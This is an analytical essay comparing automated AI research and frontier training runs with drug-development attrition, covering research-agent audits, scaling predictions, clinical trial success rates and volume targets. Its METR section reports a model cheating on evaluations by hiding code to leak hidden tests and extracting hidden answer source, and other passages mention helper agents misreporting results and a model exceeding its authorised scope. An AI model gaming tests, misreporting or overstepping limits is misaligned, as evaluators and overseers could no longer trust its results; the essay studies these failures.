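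Both systems used language models less capable than current ones, so these rates may not apply to newer agents. But a better model would not necessarily fix the selection problem, because the systems' designers gave the selection step access to the test scores. Withholding the scores until the final evaluation would remove the problem regardless of the model.

Luo and colleagues then asked another language model to audit projects for these faults. When it saw only the finished paper, it flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. In the cascade formula, a project passes if the auditor doesn't flag it. Auditing the paper alone raises the ratio of sound to faulty projects among those that pass by a factor of only about 1.05 (0.557/0.530), so it barely helps. With the logs and code, the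 factor is about 3.2. Even 3.2 may be too high, because the researchers planted some of the faults themselves and told the auditor which kind to look for.

Outsiders often can't carry out the better audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

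### Two AI papers judged by the original authors

An audit for known faults can't determine whether a paper answers its question. To test for this, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents could not find the answers online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work.

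One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and additional money for chips. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections.

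The agents handled some of the checks well. In the personas project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. In the tables project, repeating the experiment on a second model appeared to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

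The agents were much worse at avoiding false negatives. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' early ideas, but rejected the most ambitious ones after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent on the tables project discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then argued that no detector of that kind could work. Suppose such an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting an approach that works. If one of the six approaches worked, the agent would miss it 70% of the time. Even if all six worked and the experiments were independent, it would miss all of them about 12% of the time.

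More criticism didn't solve the problem. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance across about fifteen rounds of revision. We can't tell from this how good it was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To measure how often it accepts good papers, researchers would have to give it some.

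Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- poor judgment about what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to flaws in the design
- failure to abandon dead ends
- poor awareness of time and money
- gradual neglect of instructions

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own Codex software, failed in most of the same ways when given the tables project. It did find a real dataset, whereas the other agents had relied mainly on synthetic ones.

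Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. The instructions required the agents to write a paper and gave them no option to report failure, which may have encouraged them to present weak negative results as findings. The core research team discloses that some members already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. These problems make the exact grades uncertain, but they don't explain why the agents relied on such weak experiments. The AI reviewers, which had no stake in the original papers, objected to many of the same faults.

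### A test of stricter verification

Chen and colleagues tested whether a stricter automatic check helps when agents produce many bad results. The test was part of the scheduling study that also compared a small language model's proposals with random ones. They pre-registered the study, fixing their predictions and analysis before collecting the main data. It covered scheduling factory orders and dividing computing work between vehicles and roadside units, using the recorded routes of Beijing taxis.

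For each problem, Chen and colleagues ran 100 pairs of sessions. In each pair, the language model proposed 20 rules and a random generator proposed another 20. Three verifiers filtered the same proposals. The weakest made minimal checks, the standard one enforced all the problem's constraints, and the strictest added a worst-case stress test. From the rules that passed, the system chose the one with the best training score and evaluated it once on new data. They predicted that the language model's advantage over random proposals would grow as the verifier became stricter.

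It did not. In scheduling, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and in the vehicle problem the advantage shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. The weak and standard verifiers led to the same choice in all 100 scheduling pairs and in 99 of 100 vehicle pairs. The strict verifier changed the choice in 14 scheduling pairs, improving the result in 10, and in 23 vehicle pairs, improving it in only one. In one vehicle session, the stress test removed a rule that would have scored 0.524 on new data, and its replacement scored zero.

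These results are weak evidence against strict verification in general, because the three verifiers were similar. In the vehicle problem, they rejected 34.8%, 35.5% and 36.1% of 310 rules designed to test them. The scheduling verifiers differed more, rejecting 0%, 1.7% and 10.9% of 119 rules, but even the strictest accepted most of them. The language model had only half a billion parameters, and its proposals within a session tended to pass or fail together, so the verifier rarely had good and bad proposals to separate.

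The study shows how a stricter test can make a cascade worse. A test that rejects a few bad candidates and a few of the best ones may not improve the ratio of good to bad, and it leaves fewer good candidates to choose from. A verifier can't add good candidates. When Chen and colleagues combined the random proposals with the language model's, the results improved significantly in scheduling, but not in the vehicle problem. They made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

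### How to count a result obtained by cheating

Even when a check reveals an invalid result, someone has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this decision when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

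GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

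| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solves 4 honestly, cheats on 9 and fails 7. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 36% if the evaluators discard the attempts where it cheated, and 65% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the model's horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the first two treatments and longer under the third.

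Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a user who needs work done within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get past the test more than the ability to do the task. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, so the estimate will be too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. In METR's case, discarding also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

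METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Chemists face a similar choice when a compound interferes with an assay. They can record it as inactive, record it as active or leave it out, but they can usually do better by retesting the compound in an assay it can't interfere with. The equivalent for METR would be to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks, although the model might then find new loopholes.

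## Frontier training runs compared with clinical trials

A result that passes every laboratory check can still fail at full scale. A drug candidate has to work in patients, and a new training method has to work in a model so large that its developer may be able to train it only once.

### How many drugs get through clinical trials

Companies test a drug in people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II usually gives the first good evidence of whether the drug works, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group of patients. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

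*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each combination of a drug and a disease as one programme. The table gives the success rate at each stage. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the number of programmes that must enter a stage to produce one approval. The numbers of people are typical ranges.

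| Stage | People in the trials | Success rate | Programmes per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 | 47.3% | 15.0 |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | 28.0% | 7.1 |
| Phase III | Hundreds to thousands | 55.0% | 2.0 |
| Regulatory review | None | 91.8% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the four rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells the underlying data, but public records give an even lower figure. *Dynamic Clinical Success Rates for Drugs in the 21st Century* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the US trial register to follow 20,398 combinations of drug and disease, and found that about 5% had succeeded in recent years.

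Both figures are below the usual benchmark of 10%, and the decline is probably real. Estimates from Citeline's database fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Zhou's team applied its method to the years behind the 10.4% figure and got 10.0%, close to Citeline's estimate.

The exact values are less certain. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* that calculating success rates phase by phase can bias the result. Drugs now in phase III passed phase I years ago, when companies may have applied different standards, so the calculation combines rates from different groups of drugs.

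The last column of the table shows how much an improvement at one stage would save. Raising the phase I success rate to 75% would cut the number of phase I programmes per approval from 15 to 9.4. Companies would still need 7.1 phase II programmes, because that number depends only on the success rates from phase II onwards. Raising the phase II rate from 28% to 40% would cut phase II programmes to 5.0 and phase I programmes to 10.5.

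Trials also take most of the time. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases take 10.8 years on average for a cancer drug and cost $670.8 million, including failed programmes and the cost of capital. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) put the whole path to an approved drug at more than 13 years and up to $6 billion, and attribute about 75% of the research cost to failures.

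The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that clinical trials took longer overall in 2025, and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months.

### Why success rates fell

The success rate fell most in phase I, from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this partly to companies enrolling patients earlier and looking for signs that the drug works, so they can save money by stopping weak candidates before larger trials.

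Success rates also fell in phases II and III. If companies were only catching the same failures sooner, the drugs that survived phase I should have done better in these later phases. Chancellor suggests that the easier drugs may already exist, and that companies are working more on cancer, where 4.7% of programmes succeed, compared with 19.1% for blood disorders. Zhou and colleagues add that phase III trials have become more complex and that many COVID-19 drugs failed. These explanations do not depend on how well companies choose their molecules, so falling success rates are weak evidence that laboratory tests have become worse.

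### The record of AI-derived drugs

AI-derived drugs have so far done better than others in phase I and about the same in phase II. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 75 had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023. Close to 90% succeeded in phase I, compared with 40–65% historically. In phase II, about 40% succeeded, which the review describes as normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives similar figures, probably from the same analysis, so it adds little independent support.

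A newer comparison found a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. The AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in phase I, substantially higher than the others. In phase II, the two groups had about the same success rate. Too few programmes had finished phase III to compare. Roland's team checked that each programme in the AI group used AI, which made the sample more reliable but small.

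Better molecules would explain this pattern. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates and absorbs it, and design software can predict some of these. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, so even a perfect molecule will fail if the target is wrong.

This result could also reflect easier projects. The cancer review cites critics who point out that most AI-derived drugs use well-understood biology and chemistry, which makes problems with safety or absorption less likely. Roland likewise found that most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, while fewer used it to find the target.

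Phase I success also depends partly on a company's willingness to continue. A startup with only one drug has strong reasons to continue after an unclear result. Roland argues that if AI companies were advancing weak drugs, their phase II results would be worse than their peers'. The test is reasonable, but drugs for familiar targets should do better than average in phase II, which could hide the effect of the weak ones.

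Too few AI-derived drugs have been tested to show whether they succeed in phase II more often than other drugs. If the true success rates were 40% for AI-derived drugs and 28% for others, about 116 AI-derived drugs would have to complete phase II to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By 2023, fewer than that had entered trials of any phase.

The baseline matters just as much. A 40% success rate looks ordinary beside the cancer review's historical average of about 40%, but impressive beside Chancellor's 28%. Roland's comparison avoids this problem by using a single dataset, and it found no advantage in phase II.

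In *From Prompt to Drug* (2026), Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi, of Insilico Medicine and Eli Lilly, expect that joining AI tools into one automated pipeline could raise the success rate in trials. But if success rates improve only in phase I, companies will need as many phase II trials per approval as before.

### From small models to a frontier run

Developers move a change from cheap experiments to a frontier run through a ladder of model sizes. Suppose a team wants to filter its training text more strictly. It trains several small models with the filter and several without, then fits a curve to each set of results:

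L(C) = A / C^α + E

Here L is the error on held-out text, C is the amount of computing used for training, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. The team estimates A, α and E from the small runs, uses the curve to predict the error of a larger model, then trains that model to check the prediction. If the prediction holds, the team moves to a still larger model. Moonshot AI scaled up the Muon optimiser this way.

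The usual evidence that this works is that a large model turned out well or that its score matched the forecast. Neither result shows whether an option the team rejected would have been better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, therefore trained models on every option, using 25 collections of training text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, or 1,050 models in total. They counted one collection as better than another if its 1-billion-parameter models had a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

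Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model takes computing roughly equal to 6 × parameters × tokens, and every model in the study trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so these models needed about 2% as much computing as the largest.

This result can also serve as an estimate of predictive validity. If the scores at both sizes follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, then

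share of pairs ranked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and a share of 80% implies a ρ of about 0.81. That is high for such a cheap test. But the 25 collections differed widely, so ρ would probably be lower among close variants.

Magnusson's team also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several small sizes and extrapolating. None gave better decisions for the same amount of computing than ranking the collections at one small size. This is probably because the curves have several unknowns to estimate from noisy results, which can cancel the benefit of seeing a trend.

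Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. For a set of easy science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute gave useful rankings. For a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the test models were almost as large as the target.

The choice of score also mattered. If a small model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 15% but a wrong answer still has a higher probability, the model has improved but its accuracy has not changed. Scoring the probabilities instead of the final answers made five benchmarks, including two of programming ability, more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target's computing.

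### When one setting reverses the ranking

Experiments on small models can be misleading even about models of the same size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same text collection, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The original version produced the better model at a lower learning rate (which sets the size of each update to the weights), but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

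Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified account of one training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in validation error is approximately

change in error ≈ −η·a + (η²/2)·c

where a measures how well the update from the training text also suits the validation text, and c measures how sharply the error curves along that update. Suppose collection A has a = 1.0 and c = 40, and collection B has a = 0.9 and c = 20. A gives the larger improvement whenever η is below 0.01, and B does above it. Neither collection is simply better at this size.

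Comparing training datasets at one standard learning rate can rule out a dataset that would have won if the learning rate had been tuned for each one. This matters because the team training the final model will tune the learning rate to whichever dataset it receives. Wang's team therefore compared 23 datasets by the results that a 1-billion-parameter model achieved after tuning for each one.

At a standard learning rate, the small model's ranking differed greatly from the tuned model's. Lowering the small model's learning rate by a factor of at least 30 raised the correlation between the two rankings above 0.95. At such low rates the first term in the formula dominates, so the curvature no longer distorts the comparison. The team also proved that the method preserves the ranking in a simplified type of network as its width grows, but the proof does not cover full language models.

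A model trained this way learns less than one trained normally. But the small run predicted the outcome better after the team made it less like the final run, whereas drug researchers usually look for laboratory models that closely resemble the disease.

The finding also applies to DataDecide, which set the learning rate by a rule based on model size and did not tune it for each collection. Its 80% figure therefore measures agreement with large models trained by the same rule, and could differ for models whose learning rate was tuned to their data.

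Neither study tested models above about a billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. Training a frontier model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens would take about 20,000 times as much computing as training the largest DataDecide models. The 80% figure comes from predicting across a much smaller increase in computing, about 44-fold, between models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

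### Why a gain can depend on scale

External validity is whether a result still holds in the setting that matters, such as a larger model or a different training recipe. König and colleagues consider a lack of external validity the main weakness of experiments on small models. A change can improve every small model that a team trains and still make no difference, or do harm, at the final size.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose C measures computing in units of one small run, and the error that training can still remove is C^(−0.05) with an old method and 1.05 × C^(−0.06) with a new one. These figures are invented. In one small run, the new method leaves 5% more error, so it looks worse. The two are equal when

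C = 1.05^(1/0.01) ≈ 131

and the new method is better in any run larger than that. At C = 20,000, the old method would need 2.7 times as much computing to match it. In the small run, the old method could match the new one with 38% of the computing.

The amount of computing a method saves therefore depends on the size of the model, and an estimate of algorithmic progress based on small models could be far from the true value for large ones. A laboratory that tested only at C = 1 would discard a method that would nearly triple the value of its frontier run.

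Testing at several sizes can reveal the trend. At C = 44, the new method leaves only 1.1% more error, down from 5%, and a team that saw the gap closing might continue. Extrapolation is useful only when options improve at different rates, which may explain why it did not help in DataDecide. If the 25 data collections mostly improved at similar rates, their ranking at one size would already contain most of the information.

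Developers can forecast some results well. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Developers can most reliably forecast a model's error on ordinary text, which falls smoothly as models grow. Forecasts of benchmark scores have a mixed record, and developers can't use small models to forecast an ability that appears only above a certain size.

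Forecasts are also unreliable when something besides size changes. König and colleagues report several findings that a curve fitted to one mixture of training text fails for another. A frontier run often combines new data, a new design and new settings, which a team may have tested separately on small models but not together.

König and colleagues point out that only larger runs can show whether small ones predict them. Drug researchers have the same difficulty, since no number of mouse experiments can show how well mice predict the response of patients. A machine learning team can at least approach the final size in steps, taking the same measurement at each one, but drug researchers have no such intermediate steps between mice and people.

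### Failures of capability and failures of safety

A large model can fail because it is not capable enough or not safe enough to release, and drugs fail for similar reasons. *From Algorithms to Assets* (Cai and Liu, 2026) attributes 40–50% of clinical failures to drugs that do not work well enough and 30% to toxicity. Filipova and colleagues found that 77% of failures had biological causes, and the rest included business decisions and cases with no published reason.

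A developer may similarly shelve a sound model because it costs too much to run or because a rival has released a better one. Unless the developer explains why, outsiders may see only that no model was released. SII and Xinxu AI disclosed that they stopped two pilot runs early, but developers have little commercial reason to report this.

GPT-6.1 Astra appears to have failed on safety. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This doesn't mean that the training run failed to produce a capable model, and counting it as a failed run would confuse safety with capability.

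Small training runs can warn a team that a planned model will be too weak, but they are much less useful for predicting whether an agent will obey limits on its actions. The smooth curves fitted to small runs forecast a model's error on text, which is a poor guide to whether it will obey those limits. Getting around the limits may also take considerable skill, so smaller models could pass a safety test only because they lack that skill.

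If capability forecasts keep improving, safety could account for a growing share of failed releases even if models do not become less safe. Similarly, when chemists reduced the number of drugs that failed because of poor absorption, other causes made up a larger share of failures.

A drug's toxicity often comes from the structure of the molecule, so chemists have to design a new compound and repeat most of the tests. The developer of an unsafe model can instead train the same model further and test it again. But the extra training may teach the model to pass the test without removing the underlying fault, so a fair retest needs situations that the training did not include.

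### One model and thousands of patients

Frontier training runs and late-stage clinical trials are both expensive and rare, and both come when changing course is difficult. But they are very different as experiments. A phase III trial usually assigns hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. If the groups are large enough and one does better, the drug is the most likely cause of the difference.

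A frontier run produces one model and has no comparison group. If the model is disappointing, its developer can't tell from the run alone whether the cause was the data, the design or an unlucky start. A good result is also hard to interpret, because a harmful change may have reduced the benefit of several useful ones.

Researchers sometimes compare pieces of training text within a single run, much as a trial compares patients. König and colleagues warn that the pieces can interfere with one another. All the pieces alter the same weights, so what a model learns from one document can depend on the others, whereas one patient's pill rarely affects another patient's health. In this respect, a frontier run is more like the treatment of a single patient than a clinical trial.

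Developers have much more control over a training run while it is under way than sponsors have over a clinical trial. They can follow the model's error from hour to hour and compare it with the forecast. They also save copies of the weights at intervals, so if training becomes unstable they can return to an earlier copy, change a setting and continue. They mainly lose the computing done since that copy and the time spent finding the fault.

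Trial organisers can monitor results too, and independent committees can stop a trial early if a drug is harming patients or is clearly effective. But doctors and patients often don't know who is receiving the drug, because knowing could influence the results. Organisers also can't return patients to the condition they were in three months earlier and try another dose. They can plan some adjustments in advance, but unplanned changes make the final comparison harder to interpret.

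The developer of a shelved model can still train it further, use it internally, or have it generate training data for a smaller model. Drug companies also find new uses for approved drugs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of alemtuzumab, which US regulators approved for a form of leukaemia in 2001 and for multiple sclerosis in 2014. A failed drug is harder to reuse, because a new disease requires new trials and any toxicity remains a problem.

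For these reasons, a disappointing frontier run probably wastes a smaller share of its cost than a failed phase III trial, but it could do more damage to a company that can afford only one run. Drug companies can tolerate a success rate of 6.7% because most programmes end before the largest trials and a few successful drugs can pay for the rest. At the same rate, a developer would pay for about 15 frontier runs to get one usable model. Developers therefore have good reason to use most of their research computing before the final run.

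### Why frontier runs have no known attrition rate

Attrition, the share of candidates that fail, cannot be compared because nobody can calculate it for frontier runs from public data. Zhou's team could count failed drugs because US law has required companies to register clinical trials since 2007, and the record remains even if a company abandons the drug. Frontier runs have no equivalent public register, so a developer can cancel a run without anyone outside the company knowing it existed.

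Counting released models leaves out the failures, and spending figures don't solve this problem. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI included money spent on models that the company never released, but didn't give their number or the reasons the company held them back. For many proprietary models, even the number of parameters is secret, so outsiders can't always tell which runs were large enough to count as frontier runs.

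Even with complete records, researchers would have to decide what counts as a run and as a failure. Suppose a developer starts ten large runs and releases models from six. It uses two other models only to generate training data, abandons one run halfway and restarts it from a saved copy, and shelves the last model. The attrition rate is 10% if only the shelved model counts as a failure, 30% if the two internal models also count, and 40% if the abandoned run does too.

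Drug researchers also have to decide when to count a project as failed. Zhou and colleagues counted a drug as failed when its developer ended the work or started no new trial for more than two years. That rule may misclassify a few slow projects, but it applies equally to every company. A similar rule for AI would require developers to register each run above a certain size before it starts, state its purpose, and later report what happened to the model. Without advance registration, developers could leave failed runs out of the record, which would inflate the reported success rate.

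## Volume targets, stopping decisions and human review

The number of drugs that fail in trials depends partly on which ones managers allow into them. Managers usually must judge a research team years before anyone knows whether its drug works, so they reward something they can count in the meantime. At AstraZeneca, this encouraged scientists to keep weak projects going. Machine learning laboratories can measure their output in similar ways, and AI has made most of those numbers easier to raise.

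### Why drug companies counted candidates

A manager can count the compounds a team makes, the candidates it nominates for development or the trials it starts.

AstraZeneca put more molecules into development and still got the same number of drugs out, according to Mene Pangalos, who joined the company in 2010 and ran its early research. In BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*, he describes the plausible calculation behind such targets. About one in ten drugs that entered human trials eventually reached patients, so doubling the number of trials should have doubled the number of drugs.

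Suppose a company's best 100 candidates yield 10 drugs. To meet a higher target, it adds 100 candidates that it would otherwise have dropped, each with a 1% chance of success. It can now expect 11 drugs, but its trial costs have roughly doubled and its success rate has fallen from 10% to 5.5%. A team paid per candidate would still earn twice as much.

Volume targets were a problem at other companies besides AstraZeneca. IQVIA's *A New Look at R&D Productivity* lists them among the internal causes of the drug industry's low productivity, along with poor decision-making and exaggerated hopes for new technology.

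### AstraZeneca's review of its own projects

In 2011 AstraZeneca's scientists finished a review of the company's projects from 2005 to 2010, which they published three years later. They found that, compared with the rest of the industry, an exceptional number of AstraZeneca's drugs had passed phase I and a disproportionate number had then failed in phase II (Krol, 2014, *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*).

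One likely reason is that, according to Pangalos, teams handled safety problems by lowering the dose, usually until the drug no longer worked. A drug can pass phase I, which mainly tests safety, at a dose too low to help anyone, but it will then fail in phase II.

Teams also inflated their numbers with back-up molecules, which are meant to replace the main candidate if it fails. According to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*, Pangalos told an industry conference that back-ups made up about half of the molecules in development. Many differed only slightly from the main candidate. In one project, seven back-ups all failed because of the same toxicology finding. If each had an independent 50% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would have been 99%, but if all seven were bound to pass or fail together, it would have been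 50%, the same as for a single back-up.

The reviewers also found that many projects had weak biological evidence behind them. In 40% of the projects that ended for lack of efficacy, teams said they had lacked clear evidence linking the target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Where teams reported a genetic link between the target and the human disease, only 27% of phase II projects had failed by the time of the review. Hindsight may have influenced some of these answers, since people may remember having more doubts once they know a project failed.

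AstraZeneca then adopted a framework called the five Rs: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. The company reduced the number of projects in early development and expected teams to explain how each drug should affect the disease. By its own figures, the share of candidates that got from nomination to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. At those rates, the number of candidates needed for each one that completed phase III fell from 25 to about five.

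### What else could explain the improvement

*Six decades of evidence*, an article on why drugs fail, points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, selected patients and assessed safety at the same time. We therefore can't tell from the rise to 19% how much any one change contributed. Pascal Soriot, who became chief executive in 2012, also cut research back to areas where he thought the company could compete. Dropping difficult diseases would raise the success rate even if scientists made decisions as before.

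Other companies may have improved too. *The endless frontier?*, a study of drug industry productivity, found that companies were ending non-viable projects sooner and that attrition had fallen at every stage of development, although the change in phase III was not statistically significant. Citeline's figures show overall success rates falling from 2014 onwards, so any industry-wide improvement was probably short-lived.

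AstraZeneca also started from an unusually bad position, so some recovery would have been likely by chance alone. The later projects may have been easier too. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. Few drugs could have gone from nomination to the end of phase III between 2012 and 2016, so the 19% probably combines the success rates of different drugs at different stages, which can bias the result.

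According to Krol, success rates rose in preclinical work and phase II but fell in phase I. This is the best evidence that better decisions helped. Easier diseases or better chemistry should have raised all three rates. We would expect the phase I rate to fall if managers had begun stopping weak drugs that they would previously have let through.

### Truth-seeking and progression-seeking

A progression-seeking team tries to get its project to the next milestone, while a truth-seeking team tries to find out whether the project will work, even if the answer ends it. Two such teams can run the same number of experiments and differ only in which they run first. The progression-seeking team starts with the tests its drug is likely to pass.

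In cystic fibrosis, an early test could end a drug project. The disease comes from a faulty chloride channel in cell membranes, which affects both the lungs and the saltiness of sweat. Scannell and Singh describe how the company Vertex restored the channel's activity in patients' cells and then measured chloride in patients' sweat. A fall within days predicted better long-term lung function. A company could therefore decide in advance to stop if chloride did not fall, instead of waiting for the results of a long lung trial.

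Suppose 28 of 100 drugs would succeed in phase II and each trial costs $30 million. An early test costs $1 million per drug and stops 70% of the drugs that would fail, but also 10% of those that would succeed. These costs and error rates are invented.

| | Without the early test | With the early test |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering phase II | 100 | 46.8 |
| Total cost | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
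| Successful drugs | 28 | 25.2 |
| Cost per successful drug | $107 million | $60 million |

The company saves about $1.5 billion but loses 2.8 good drugs, so the test is worthwhile unless each of those drugs would have been worth more than about $530 million. Some drugs are worth far more. AstraZeneca wrote off the cancer drug olaparib, then revived it after its scientists found it could help patients with mutations in the BRCA genes. Truth-seeking therefore also means checking whether a failed test had a fair chance of detecting a benefit.

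When a project faces several tests, any of which could end it, the order affects the cost. Suppose test A costs c_A and has a probability q_A of ending the project, and test B has c_B and q_B. If the results are independent, the expected costs are

A first: c_A + (1 − q_A)·c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − q_B)·c_A

If an idea must pass two tests, A and B, running A first uses fewer resources on average when c_A/q_A is smaller than c_B/q_B, where c is the resources a test uses and q is its chance of ending the idea. In machine learning, suppose a comparison with an equally tuned baseline takes 100 chip-hours and has a 50% chance of ending an idea, while a larger run takes 1,000 chip-hours and has a 60% chance. Starting with the baseline comparison takes 600 chip-hours on average, and starting with the larger run takes 1,040.

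A good test also needs someone willing to act on the result. Scannell and colleagues treat a management committee as another decision tool, whose predictive validity can fall far below what its information would allow if its members are biased or careless. To reduce bias in choosing laboratory models, they recommend defining good performance before evaluating any of them. The same practice would help with stopping decisions, because a bad result is harder to explain away once people have agreed on what counts as one.

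### What machine learning laboratories could count

The table lists hypothetical targets that a machine learning laboratory could set, each with a check that needs few resources and could reveal a lack of progress.

| Target | How it can rise without progress | Inexpensive check |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers split one result into several papers | Repeat the main result before writing it up |
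| Experiments | Agents run many variations of one weak idea | Test the assumption that all the variations share |
| Merged code | Programmers split changes or add unneeded features | Remove a feature and see whether anything gets worse |
| Benchmark gains | Researchers tune the new method more than the old one | Give the old method the same tuning |

AI makes the first three easy to inflate, since a system that can write a paper for $15 can meet almost any target for the number of papers. Fifty experiments can also look like 50 separate attempts when they all share one fault, as AstraZeneca's seven back-ups did.

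Machine learning researchers risk less than drug companies when they stop a project, because they can save the code and return to it later. But agents can abandon ideas too readily. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small experiments on artificial data. Rewarding agents for the number of ideas they rule out would probably encourage more of these weak experiments.

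### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer set a volume target of this sort, asking engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

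The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of developers whose AI use had not changed. In their main estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools, then kept growing with use.

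He and colleagues found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. The gains were mostly in newer code, while the effect on code from before 2022 was small and not statistically significant. If the age of the code caused this difference, researchers who write new code for each experiment might gain more than engineers who maintain old systems.

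These gains came under favourable conditions, including unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues regard them as an upper bound for the industry. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and two other methods of estimating the effect gave smaller, less certain results. The researchers warn that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity and doesn't measure how useful the code was.

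### How reviewers coped

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and still approved about half without comment.

Because total volume grew so much, people did more careful reviewing than before, even though the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell. The number with such a comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39), while the number that reached the product without any human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

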